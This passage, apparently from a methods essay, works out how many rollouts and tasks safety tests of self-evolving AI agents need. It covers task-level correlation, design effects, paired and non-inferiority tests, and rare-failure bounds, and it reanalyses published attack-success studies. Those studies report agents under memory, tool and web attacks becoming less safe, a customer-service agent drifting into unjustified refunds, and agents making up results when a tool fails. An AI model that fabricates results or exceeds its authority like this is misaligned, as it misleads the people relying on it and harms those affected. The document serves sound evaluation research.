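The measured rate on a single task can differ from R for two reasons. First, the task may be more or less dangerous than average. The between-task variance, B, is the variance of pᵢ from one task to another. Second, the rollouts may come out luckily or unluckily. One rollout of task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of this over all tasks is the within-task variance, W. Taking the mean of m rollouts divides it by m, so the measured rate on one task varies around R with variance B + W/m. Taking the mean over N independently drawn tasks divides that by N:

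Var(R̂) = B/N + W/(Nm).

Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding replications reduces only the second. If the total number of rollouts, Nm, is fixed, so is the second term, and the most precise design is to run as many tasks as possible once each.

The intraclass correlation is the between-task share of the variance:

ρ = B/(B + W).

The patchy agent described earlier, whose failures all fall on the same tasks, has ρ = 1, and the erratic agent, which is equally risky on every task, has ρ = 0. For example, an agent that is always safe on 76% of tasks and unsafe in 36% of rollouts on the other 24% has an unsafe rate of 8.6% and ρ = 0.3.

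When each outcome is simply safe or unsafe, B + W equals R(1 − R), so the formula becomes

Var(R̂) = R(1 − R)/N × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

The variance never falls below ρR(1 − R)/N, however large m is. Repeating N tasks therefore gives at most the precision of running N/ρ tasks once each. With ρ = 0.3, no number of repeats on 100 tasks estimates R more precisely than running about 333 tasks once each.

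The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for an unsafe rate of 10% and ρ = 0.3.

| Total rollouts | The same 100 tasks, repeated | New tasks, run once each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| No limit | 1.6 | 0 |

### These tasks, or tasks of this kind

These standard errors apply to a claim about the whole population of tasks that the test tasks were drawn from. For a claim about only the N tasks in the test, the between-task term drops out, leaving a variance of W/(Nm). With the table's 100 tasks and ten replications of each, the standard error is 0.8 points for a claim about those 100 tasks and 1.8 points for a claim about all tasks of that kind.

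The usual formula for independent rollouts gives neither the standard error for a fixed set of tasks nor the standard error for similar tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent on 128 tasks in two sessions, with four runs of each task per session. The agent succeeded in 19.5% of runs, for which the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points per session. But 83 tasks failed in all eight runs and 10 succeeded in all eight, so only 35 had mixed results. Differences between runs of the same task made up 34% of the variance, so the standard error for those 128 tasks is only 1.0 point. The same share makes ρ about 0.66, which puts the standard error for similar tasks at about 3.0 points.

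Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same pattern when they ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. GPT-4.1's solve rate was 59.6%. The 95% interval for that rate was 8.6 points wide when they treated all 495 runs as independent. It was 4.1 points wide when they estimated the rate on those 99 problems alone, and 18.2 points wide when they estimated it for new problems of the same kind. In simulations based on three of the models, the interval that assumes independence contained the true rate for similar problems only 60% to 72% of the time, instead of 95%.

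NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in accuracy on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set of similar questions. A team that reruns a fixed list of past incidents to check that none has recurred in an evolving agent needs a result only for that list. A developer about to release the agent needs a result that also covers similar tasks, since users will bring tasks that were not in the test.

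The wider claim also requires the tasks to be a fair sample of some larger set. SHE uses the first 200 tasks in Agent-SafetyBench, not a random sample. The formula doesn't account for any systematic difference between those tasks and the other 1,800, or between the benchmark and real use.

### Measured correlations in agent evaluations

Mustahsan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that evaluators report the intraclass correlation alongside accuracy. They tested agents on all 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require reasoning, calculation or tools and have three levels of difficulty. They also used a random 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, where each answer combines facts from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times.

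| Benchmark | Questions | ρ, GPT-4o with search | ρ, GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 53 | 0.561 | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | 86 | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 | 26 | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 50 | 0.735 | 0.496 |

The correlation depends on the model as well as the benchmark. GPT-5 had the higher value on every level of GAIA but the lower one on FRAMES. An evolving agent's correlation may also change from round to round, even if the tasks stay the same.

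Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that 8 to 16 trials per question are enough for structured tasks and that complex reasoning needs at least 32. The estimate of ρ stabilized at these numbers, but measuring the average success or unsafe rate well takes far fewer trials per question. To measure that average, they recommend more questions and fewer trials of each. In their example, where B is five times W, 400 runs spread over 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on 10 questions.

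Even for estimating ρ, the recommended numbers are higher than necessary. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate B as the variance of the measured task averages, which also includes chance variation of W/m, so their estimate of ρ is too high when there are few trials. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 3, it fell from 0.428 with two trials to 0.341 with eight and 0.313 with 32. If the true value were 0.296, this bias alone would produce average estimates of about 0.48, 0.35 and 0.31. Most of the apparent convergence is therefore due to the bias shrinking as trials are added.

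Zhou and colleagues remove the bias by subtraction. If p̂ᵢ is the measured rate on task i, the estimates are

Ŵ = the average over tasks of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × m/(m − 1),

B̂ = the variance of the p̂ᵢ across tasks − Ŵ/m.

They tested this by estimating ρ from half of their problems and comparing it with the value from the other half. Two or three runs per problem gave an average error of 0.09 to 0.11, and using all five runs on both halves still left an error of 0.08, because the halves contained different problems. A few runs per problem are enough for a rough estimate, and further improvement comes mainly from adding problems.

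### Tasks that always fail, and tasks that fail half the time

Two extreme cases show how little a single recommended number of trials can say about the precision of an unsafe rate.

If five of 100 tasks always end unsafely and the other 95 never do, one rollout of each gives the exact rate on those tasks, and 31 more of each would only repeat the same results. The standard error of the estimated rate across similar tasks would be 2.2 percentage points after either 100 or 3,200 rollouts. Running 3,200 different tasks once each would reduce it to 0.4 points.

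Now suppose that every task ends unsafely half the time. A repeated rollout then adds as much information as a rollout of a new task, and 3,200 rollouts give a standard error of 0.9 points whether they repeat tasks or add new ones. Two rollouts of each of 100 tasks are enough for a standard error of 3.5 points. A single task's unsafe rate is much harder to measure than the overall rate. Even 32 rollouts of one task leave a 95% interval of about plus or minus 17 points, so an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a particular task is may need more than the recommended number.

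The second case also shows that a low correlation does not make the average rate harder to estimate. When each task runs once, the standard error for similar tasks is √(R(1 − R)/N) whatever the correlation, and with more rollouts per task a lower correlation makes it smaller. Mustahsan and colleagues describe values below 0.5 as poor reliability and warn that single-run results are then unreliable, but their labels come from fields such as medicine, where researchers use the correlation to see how well a measurement tells patients apart. Here the tasks take the place of the patients, so a low value means that one rollout is a poor guide to which tasks are dangerous. That is a problem for a loop that diagnoses individual failures. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks are meant to measure systems, and that treating the test item as the object of measurement answers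 a different question.

Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs, which helps to rank agent configurations on one task but doesn't show how many rollouts each task needs in a safety test. Their correlation, ρ = 0.46, is the share of variance that comes from differences between configurations, not between tasks. The reliability of an average of m runs is mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), so averaging five runs raises reliability from 0.46 to 0.81.

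### Correlations for unsafe outcomes

Fewer studies have measured the correlation for harmful behavior, and their values differ widely. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on 20 business-software tasks and detected damage by comparing the database before and after each run. The correlation was 0.21 across 100 combinations of model and task, and 0.12 in an earlier set of models used to develop the test. No combination caused damage in more than 12 of its 16 runs. However, Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage often but not always, which tends to lower the correlation.

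Other tests give higher values. In the results that Feng and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 4.8 on coding tasks, 88% of task-harness pairs had the same result in all four runs, and the counts imply a correlation of about 0.8. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) found 0.48 in a pilot on office tasks such as managing email and shared documents, although its scores also measured how well the agent did the work. The correlation also depends on what is measured. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, it was 0.27 to 0.31 for task completion and near zero for some other scores on the same scenarios.

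An evaluator therefore can't safely reuse a value from another test. Even a direct estimate is imprecise when there are few tasks. Among the 13 damage-producing combinations in Khurdi's development set, the estimate of B was negative, which is impossible for a true variance. Khurdi set it to zero and warned that this did not prove the tasks were equally dangerous.

### Five attacks on one task

Safety tests often run each task under several attacks. Rollouts of one task under five attacks resemble each other more than rollouts of five different tasks do, so they form what statisticians call a cluster, a group of related observations. For example, an agent that tends to install software without permission may do so whether the attacker tampers with its memory, its tools or a web page it reads.

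If each of N tasks has k rollouts, counting every attack and replication, the variance of the average rate is

R(1 − R)/(Nk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for Nk independent rollouts. The second is the design effect, which measures how much clustering inflates that variance. The formula is the earlier one rearranged, except that ρ is now the correlation between any two rollouts of the same task, including those under different attacks. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the number of independent rollouts that would be equally informative.

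In each round of Safety Harness Evolution, the incumbent makes 150 attacked rollouts, which are ten rollouts of each of 15 tasks (five attacks with two replications). Qu and colleagues do not report a standard error or a correlation, so the following figures are calculations from their design. At an unsafe rate of 8.6%, which is the rate of their starting harness on the held-out tasks, 150 independent rollouts would have a standard error of

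√(0.086 × 0.914/150) = 2.3 points.

If we assume a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error becomes 2.3 × √3.7, or about 4.4 points, and the 150 rollouts are equivalent to about 41 independent ones. With so few tasks, a 95% interval should also use a multiplier of about 2.14 instead of 1.96, so it would run from zero to about 18%. This measurement could not distinguish a fairly safe harness from one twice as dangerous on tasks of this kind.

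More replications would barely reduce the standard error. The harness accepted in round 5 stayed in use for 12 rounds, which produced 1,800 attacked rollouts on the same 15 tasks. Under the same assumption, this twelvefold increase reduces it only from 4.4 points to 4.0.

Using a single correlation is a simplification, because two rollouts under the same attack are probably more alike than two under different attacks. With correlations of 0.6 for the same attack and 0.3 for different attacks, the standard error for one round would be 4.6 points, so the simplification makes little difference here.

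### How precise SHE's reported improvement is

The final evaluation ran 925 attacked rollouts per harness, one for each of the 185 held-out tasks under each of the five attacks. This count is based on the appendix by Qu and colleagues, because the guide to their released code does not give the number of replications.

The average attack success rate fell from 8.6% with the starting harness to 5.5% with the evolved one, or from about 80 unsafe rollouts to about 50. The next table gives the precision of that 3.1-point fall, again calculated from the published rates. The calculation treats the two harnesses as if they had run on separate sets of tasks.

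| | Independent rollouts | Correlation of 0.3 within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect, five rollouts per task | 1 | 2.2 |
| Standard error of the fall | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Fall divided by its standard error | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 95% interval for the fall | 0.8 to 5.4 points | −0.4 to 6.6 points |

The improvement would be statistically significant by the usual rule if the rollouts were independent, but would fall just short if their correlation were 0.3. It stops being significant at a correlation of about 0.19, which is within the range that studies have measured for unsafe outcomes.

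This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Both harnesses ran on the same 185 tasks, so comparing them task by task can cancel some of the variation between tasks, as the next section explains. The evidence is also stronger for the narrower claim that the evolved harness is safer on those 185 tasks, because only run-to-run noise affects that claim.

Qu and colleagues did not include the rollout outputs in their code release, so outsiders can't calculate the actual correlation or do the task-by-task comparison from the released files. A table showing whether each harness behaved safely on each task and attack would be enough for both.

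The study could have measured the overall fall more precisely with the same number of rollouts by using 925 of Agent-SafetyBench's tasks, each under only one attack. The standard error of the overall fall would have been 1.2 points instead of 1.8. Every attack would still have had 185 tasks, so the rates for individual attacks would have been just as precise. However, comparing one attack with another would have been harder, since the attacks would no longer have shared tasks.

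### When repetition is worth the cost

Adding tasks isn't always cheap. Someone has to write each new task, build its environment and define what counts as unsafe. If a new task costs c times as much as one rollout, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise design for a given budget uses about

m = √(c × W/B) = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

replications per task. If a task costs as much as ten rollouts and ρ is 0.3, this comes to about five replications. If ρ is 0.8, the formula gives 1.6, so the evaluator should run each task once or twice. When suitable tasks already exist and cost almost nothing to add, one rollout each is best until they run out. The exact choice matters little, because precision changes slowly around the optimum. In Zhou and colleagues' data, using five runs when about 16 would have been best widened the interval by only 1.3%.

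Repeating some rollouts is useful even when new tasks are free. An evaluator needs at least two rollouts of each task, or of each task in a random subset, to separate B from W and calculate how much the result would vary if the same tasks were rerun. Running a task again under a different attack doesn't replace a repeat rollout, because a changed result could come from the attack or from chance.

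Evaluators can also allow for clustering without choosing a value for ρ. Li and colleagues did this for *ClawsBench* with a cluster bootstrap. They drew whole tasks at random, with replacement, kept all the rollouts of each task they drew, and recalculated the unsafe rate. Repeating this many times shows how much the rate would vary with a different set of tasks. The method works for any number of attacks or replications per task, but it needs a reasonable number of tasks, and 15 is a small number.

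Adding tasks or replications will not remove a judge model's consistent leniency towards one agent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* treats this leniency as a separate part of the variance and shows that only adding judges reduces it.

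## How many rollouts it takes to show that safety changed between rounds

A change in the unsafe rate between two versions is harder to measure than either rate alone, because the difference includes the chance error of both measurements and is usually smaller than the rates themselves. A study can therefore estimate each rate fairly well and still have too few rollouts to tell which version is safer.

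### The sample size for a difference

Suppose two versions have true unsafe rates p₁ and p₂, and each makes n independent rollouts. The standard error of the measured difference is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

A difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of that, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives

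n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Qu and colleagues reported a fall from 8.6% to 5.5% for Safety Harness Evolution. The bracketed term in the formula is 0.0786 + 0.0520 = 0.1306 and the squared difference is 0.00096, so detecting a fall of this size takes about 1,065 rollouts per version, or 2,130 in total. Their 925 rollouts per harness would have given about 74% power if they had been independent. Running several attacks on each task multiplies the requirement by the design effect, which brings it to about 2,340 per version at the value of 2.2 assumed earlier.

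Lower rates need more rollouts, even when the proportional improvement is the same.

| Unsafe rate, before and after | Independent rollouts per version |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 196 |
| 10% to 5% | 431 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,313 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,665 |

When unsafe outcomes are rare, detecting a halving of their rate takes about 47/p₁ rollouts per version, where p₁ is the worse version's rate. By then, the worse version will have produced about 47 unsafe outcomes.

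A single round of Safety Harness Evolution uses 150 attacked rollouts of the incumbent. If the candidate also had 150 and all the rollouts were independent, the power to detect a fall from 8.6% to 5.5% would be only about 18%. The measured fall would have to reach 5.8 points to be significant, nearly twice the true fall. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites research on how language-model tests with low power exaggerate the effects they detect.

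### Comparing versions task by task

Evaluators can often save rollouts by running both versions on the same tasks. If each version runs once per task, only the discordant pairs, where one version is safe and the other unsafe, provide evidence about which version is safer. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only these pairs. If the versions are equally safe, each discordant pair is as likely to favor one as the other.

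Let ψ be the share of pairs that are discordant and δ the true difference between the rates. The number of tasks needed for 80% power is

n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ².

The table applies this to the same fall of 3.1 points.

| Discordant pairs | Only the old version unsafe | Only the new version unsafe | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (the minimum) | 3.1% | 0% | 250 |
| 6% | 4.55% | 1.45% | 490 |
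| 10% | 6.55% | 3.45% | 815 |
| 13.2% (unrelated outcomes) | 8.1% | 5.0% | 1,070 |

Each task takes one rollout of each version, so these numbers can be compared directly with the 1,065 above. Pairing reduces the number of rollouts needed by more than half at 6% discordance and by about a quarter at 10%.

Pairing saves more when risk is concentrated in particular tasks. If the same tasks remain the risky ones after the change, 10% discordance corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.25, and 6% to about 0.56. Pairing saves nothing when the correlation is zero and becomes more useful as it rises, whereas repeated rollouts become less useful.

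Small studies should use the exact form of the test, which computes the coin-toss probabilities directly. Five discordant pairs that all favor the new version give a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, and six give 3.1%, so no result with fewer than six discordant pairs can be significant at the 5% level. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used the exact test to see whether an agent made better decisions when it was told who had authorized a request. Each comparison had 45 items, so only a change of at least six items, or 13 percentage points, could be significant.

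McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applies it to 500 pairs from 100 tasks but acknowledges that pairs from the same task are not independent, so it also counts how many tasks improved and how many got worse. With several rollouts per task, an evaluator can instead average each version's results on each task and take the difference dᵢ between the two averages. Dividing the standard deviation of the dᵢ by √N, where N is the number of tasks, gives a standard error that accounts for both pairing and clustering.

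Pairing could strengthen the borderline evidence for Safety Harness Evolution. If 10% of the 925 pairs were discordant and the design effect for the differences was again 2.2, the standard error would be 1.5 points instead of 1.8, and the fall would be 2.0 standard errors instead of 1.8. At 6% discordance, the fall would be 2.6 standard errors. The actual discordance is unknown without the task-level results.

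### Nine runs of 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement between coding agents takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, at the 5% significance level with 80% power. Each run covers all 500 tasks in the benchmark, so these are 4,500 and 18,000 trajectories per agent. Comparing two agents takes twice as many.

The numbers come from the formula

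n = 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)²,

where Δ is the improvement and σ is the standard deviation of the score from one run to the next. The table uses σ = 1.5 points, the median in their data. At the highest value they observed, 1.8 points, the requirements rise to 13 and 51 runs. Detecting a 2-point improvement with 95% power takes 15 runs at the median.

A smaller benchmark needs more runs because its score varies more. With 185 similar tasks, σ would be about 2.5 points, and detecting a 2-point improvement would take 24 runs, or 4,440 trajectories. The total number of trajectories is therefore a better guide than the number of runs. At an unsafe rate near 5%, where σ is at most about 1 point for 500 tasks, 15 runs would be enough to detect a 1-point change, though that change would be a fifth of the unsafe rate.

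The table applies only to those 500 tasks, not to similar tasks in general. It also treats σ as known, so its one-run entries hold only if earlier runs have already shown how much the score varies.

### "No significant change" and "no worse"

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that an evolving agent is still as safe as it was. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measured the same violation rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −16.2 to +16.2 points. The paper rightly doesn't claim that either model is safer, but an interval that wide doesn't show that they are equally safe either.

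Showing that a new version is no worse requires a non-inferiority test. The evaluator first chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in the unsafe rate. The new version passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase is below the margin. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the test assumes the new version is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. In a small study, the new version will therefore usually fail this test, while an ordinary significance test will usually find no significant increase in the unsafe rate.

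Medical researchers use this method to test cheaper or gentler treatments. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes the CAP-IT trial, which compared shorter and lower-dose courses of antibiotics with standard ones for children with pneumonia. The measured difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The new treatment passed because this interval was within the 8-point margin.

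If two versions have the same true unsafe rate R and the margin is M, the number of independent rollouts per version for 80% power is

n = 2.8² × 2R(1 − R)/M².

At a 5% rate, a 2-point margin requires about 1,860 rollouts per version, and a 1-point margin requires about 7,450. If the new version is actually 1 point safer, the 2-point margin requires only about 750 per version.

The margin should depend on how much additional harm people will accept. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a month and its operator will accept at most 50 additional incidents a month. The margin is then 0.5 percentage points, and at a 5% unsafe rate the test needs about 30,000 rollouts per version. An operator who can't run that many can monitor the deployment more closely or limit the agent's permissions, but should not widen the margin to make the test smaller. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which uses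 a 2-point margin for accuracy, recommends a smaller one where mistakes are more serious.

*Operon-S1* (2026), a study of biomedical agents, instead bases its margin on the variation between baseline runs. With five runs, the margin is 1.25 times their standard deviation. This rule accepts larger losses on noisier tests, when a safety rule should accept smaller ones. A margin fixed in percentage points can also be too generous when the unsafe rate is low, since a 2-point margin would allow a 1% rate to triple.

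*Stateful CARS* (2026) compared the usefulness of agents with and without a method for enforcing rules, with a margin fixed in advance that allowed a loss of 10 points. It tested six variants on the same 15 tasks, which were too few for this margin. Four variants failed because their intervals were wider than the margin. Two variants of one configuration had differences of −13.3 and +13.3 points. The paper attributes these failures to a lack of power, does not treat them as evidence of harm, and estimates that the comparison needs 10 to 100 times as many tasks. *Safety Harness Evolution* also uses 15 tasks in its selection set.

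Small permitted increases in the unsafe rate can add up over rounds. If each of 20 rounds may raise the rate by up to 1 percentage point, the agent could pass every test and end up 20 points worse. The evaluator should therefore also compare each version with the starting one, using a margin for the total increase.

### Testing every round

If safety hasn't changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. Tests between rounds are rarely independent. If an evaluator measures the starting version once and compares 20 later versions with it, using the same number of rollouts for each, the chance is about 42%. False alarms then tend to cluster, because a first measurement that makes the starting version look unusually safe makes every later version look worse by comparison.

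The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.25%, and detecting the fall from 8.6% to 5.5% takes about 2,030 independent rollouts per version instead of 1,065. Holm's method is never less powerful than this correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

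Evaluators must also decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* corrects all 18 of its main tests as one group. *IRTIQA* (2026), which tests whether what an agent learns in English carries over to Urdu, corrects only the three language comparisons within each combination of system, dataset and measure. Smaller groups make each difference easier to detect but allow more false alarms across the whole study.

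If the question is whether evolution changed safety overall, one planned comparison between the first and last versions avoids the problem. Another option is to fit a straight line to the unsafe rates of all versions and test its slope. The next table compares these options for 21 versions, counting the starting one, assuming an unsafe rate near 10% and independent rollouts.

| Design | Total rollouts | Standard error of the change from first to last |
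|---|---|---|
| First and last versions, 100 rollouts each | 200 | 4.2 points |
| Line through 21 versions, 100 rollouts each | 2,100 | 2.2 points |
| First and last versions, 1,050 rollouts each | 2,100 | 1.3 points |

If an evaluator has already tested every version, fitting a line uses the data better than comparing only the first and last versions. If no rollouts have been run yet and only the total change matters, it is better to run them all on the first and last versions. The evaluator must choose the last version before seeing the results, because picking the worst-looking round afterwards brings back the problem of multiple tests.

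A fitted line can also misstate the change if safety doesn't change steadily. It shows only 26% of the true increase if the unsafe rate jumps after the starting version and then stays level, and about 143% if the jump comes halfway through. Both patterns may occur in practice. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* reports sharp early increases followed by plateaus, and *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a customer-service agent whose safety was stable until it collapsed around round 60. That agent was tested on only ten queries every ten rounds, so each query moved the rate by 10 points. However, its logs are separate evidence of the collapse, since they show that the agent began giving refunds too freely just after it received a high rating for an unjustified one.

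### Losses of safety in *Your Agent May Misevolve*

This study measured safety before and after several kinds of evolution. On the harmful-prompt and harmful-code tests, each published percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which is consistent with one rollout per task. The last column divides each change by its standard error, assuming the results before and after evolution are independent. Values above 1.96 are statistically significant at the 5% level when each change is tested alone.

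| What evolved | Test | Tasks | Result | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, four models | SALAD-Bench | about 21,300 | Safe rate fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points | 13 to 23 |
| Weights, four models | HarmBench | 400 | Safe rate fell by 4.5 to 7.8 points | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Weights, four models | HEx-PHI | 300 | Safe rate fell by 3 to 12 points | 0.7 to 3.0 |
| Weights, two coding models | RedCode-Gen | 160 | Refusals fell from about 32% to 0.6% and 5.0% | 8.2 and 6.7 |
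| Weights, SEAgent | RiOSWorld | 140 | Unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% | 2.7 |
| Memory, SE-Agent | RedCode-Gen | 160 | Attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6% | 6.1 |
| Workflow, AFlow | RedCode-Gen | 160 | Attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1% | 5.8 |

The safety losses from self-training are well beyond sampling noise, mainly because SALAD-Bench is large. On HarmBench and HEx-PHI, five of the eight drops are significant when tested individually, but only two remain significant after Holm's correction. Those two benchmarks alone would have left considerable doubt about some of the models.

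The result for SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, is less certain than the table suggests. Its rates before and after evolution, 39.5% and 55.3%, don't correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 140, and the rates for individual categories imply different numbers of cases before and after. On multimedia tasks, for example, the rate rose from 60.0%, which requires a multiple of 5 cases, to 91.7%, which fits 11 out of 12. Some cases therefore seem to be missing, with different ones missing before and after evolution. The rise is still significant if each total includes at least 75 cases, but the missing cases could have made it look larger or smaller. If all 140 counted, the 95% interval for the rise would be about 4 to 27 points.

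The memory and workflow losses on RedCode-Gen are clear. Successful attacks on SE-Agent rose from 1 to 33 of 160 tasks. Since only one task was unsafe at first, at most one can have become safe, so at least 32 became unsafe, even though we don't have the individual results. A separate memory test gave seven models hand-written records of past successes and failures on 40 cases, with three runs. No model acted unsafely without the records. With them, the safest model, GPT-5, acted unsafely in 14 of 40 cases in one run, far more than chance would explain. But because people wrote the records, the test shows that a misleading memory can make a model unsafe and doesn't measure how often evolution produces one.

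The tool experiments did not measure safety before evolution, so they show high risk but not a decline in safety. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 56% to 76% of 25 cases, depending on the model. The best and worst models differ by five cases, which could be chance. When asked to adopt outside software containing hidden malicious code, six models each refused between 1 and 27 of 371 samples.

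Several smaller findings in the paper are within the noise:

- Additional safety training raised one model's safe rate on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%. The paper calls this partially effective, but the gain is 13 prompts out of 400, or 0.9 standard errors.
- Memory raised the rate at which two models made up results when a tool failed, from 63.3% to 73.3% and from 60.0% to 70.0%. Each rise is three cases out of 30. Even if no case changed in the other direction, the exact p-value would be 25%.
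- One model's attack success rose by 28.7 points after workflow evolution and 21.9 after memory evolution, and the paper concludes that the model is more susceptible to the former. The gap of 6.8 points has a standard error of 7.2, because it combines the errors of four measurements.

### Losses of safety from accumulated experience

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* tested seven models before and after they built up a memory from harmless tasks. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, and its percentages are again consistent with one rollout per task. These results are for a memory that was fixed before testing.

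| Benchmark | Tasks | Rise in attack success | Average rise | Models with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 100 | 6 to 14 points | 11.9 points | 2 of 7 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, web tasks | 657 | 1.8 to 6.7 points | 3.4 points | 1 of 7 |
| SafeAgentBench | 269 | 3.3 to 11.9 points | 7.7 points | 5 of 7 |

Only 8 of the 21 rises are individually significant, and none remains significant after Holm's correction when the calculation ignores pairing. Together, however, they are strong evidence, because all 21 changes are in the same direction and the average rises are between 3 and 5 standard errors if the models' results vary independently. The study shows that this kind of memory tends to make agents less safe on these tasks, but it can't reliably show which models it affects most.

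Pairing makes some of the individual results clearer. For agents that kept adding to their memory during use, the paper classifies why cases changed from safe to unsafe. GPT-4o's percentages on BrowserART are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the smallest number of cases that fits them is 20. Its attack success rose by 14 tasks, from 37 to 51, so if the classification covers every case that became unsafe, at least 6 others must have changed from unsafe to safe. The same reasoning works for the other four models with published results.

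| Model | Unsafe tasks out of 100 | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | p-value, unpaired | p-value, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 to 51 | 20 | 6 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 to 22 | 11 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 to 64 | 19 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 to 51 | 18 | 6 | 0.086 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 to 79 | 20 | 6 | 0.026 | 0.009 |

Four of the five rises are significant in the paired test and remain so after Holm's correction across the five models. The test required only a record of which tasks changed, not additional rollouts.

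The paper also replaced the memory with extra instructions of the same length, to check whether longer prompts were responsible. GPT-4o's attack success rate was 38%, compared with 37% originally. The 95% interval for that difference is about ±13 percentage points if one ignores pairing, so the test doesn't rule out a moderate effect of length.

In the longest experiment, the attack success rate for Qwen3-32B on 657 tasks rose from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps. The paper concludes that the change is "not stochastic" because the rate never returned to its starting level. But a 3-point rise is only about 1.1 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, and an unusually low first reading would produce the same pattern. Running the starting version several more times would help show whether the rate really rose or the first reading was low.

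## How many clean rollouts it takes to bound a rare failure

An evaluator who sees no unsafe outcome in 150 rollouts measures an unsafe rate of 0%. The usual formula then gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/150) = 0 and a 95% interval from 0% to 0%. It would give the same interval after five clean rollouts, so a rate near zero needs a different calculation.

Two versions of a model can also both show no failures in a sample even though their failure rates differ. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand rollouts typically produced no failures either before or after the training, so they could not show whether it had helped. It took a few hundred thousand rollouts to confirm that it had.

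### The rule of three

If each rollout is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n rollouts are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n independent rollouts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 150 clean rollouts, the bound is about 2%. A bound of 1% takes about 300 clean rollouts, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

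Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), an agent benchmark that counts damage, uses the rule to plan how many runs it needs to claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time, which is a few hundred per setting.

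*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thoroughly investigators looked for harm when a trial reports none. For agents, the bound covers only failures that the judge detects. If the judge catches a share s of failures, n clean verdicts bound the true rate at about 3/(ns). With a judge that catches one failure in five, 3,000 clean verdicts give a bound of 0.5% instead of 0.1%. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, so a person should check each flagged rollout before it counts as a failure.

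### One or two failures

Clopper and Pearson published a bound in 1934 that works for any number of failures. After k failures in n rollouts, the upper bound is the p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k.

With k = 0, this is the equation behind the rule of three.

| Failures | Bound after 150 rollouts | Bound after 3,000 | Rollouts for a 1% bound | Rollouts for a 0.1% bound (approximate) |
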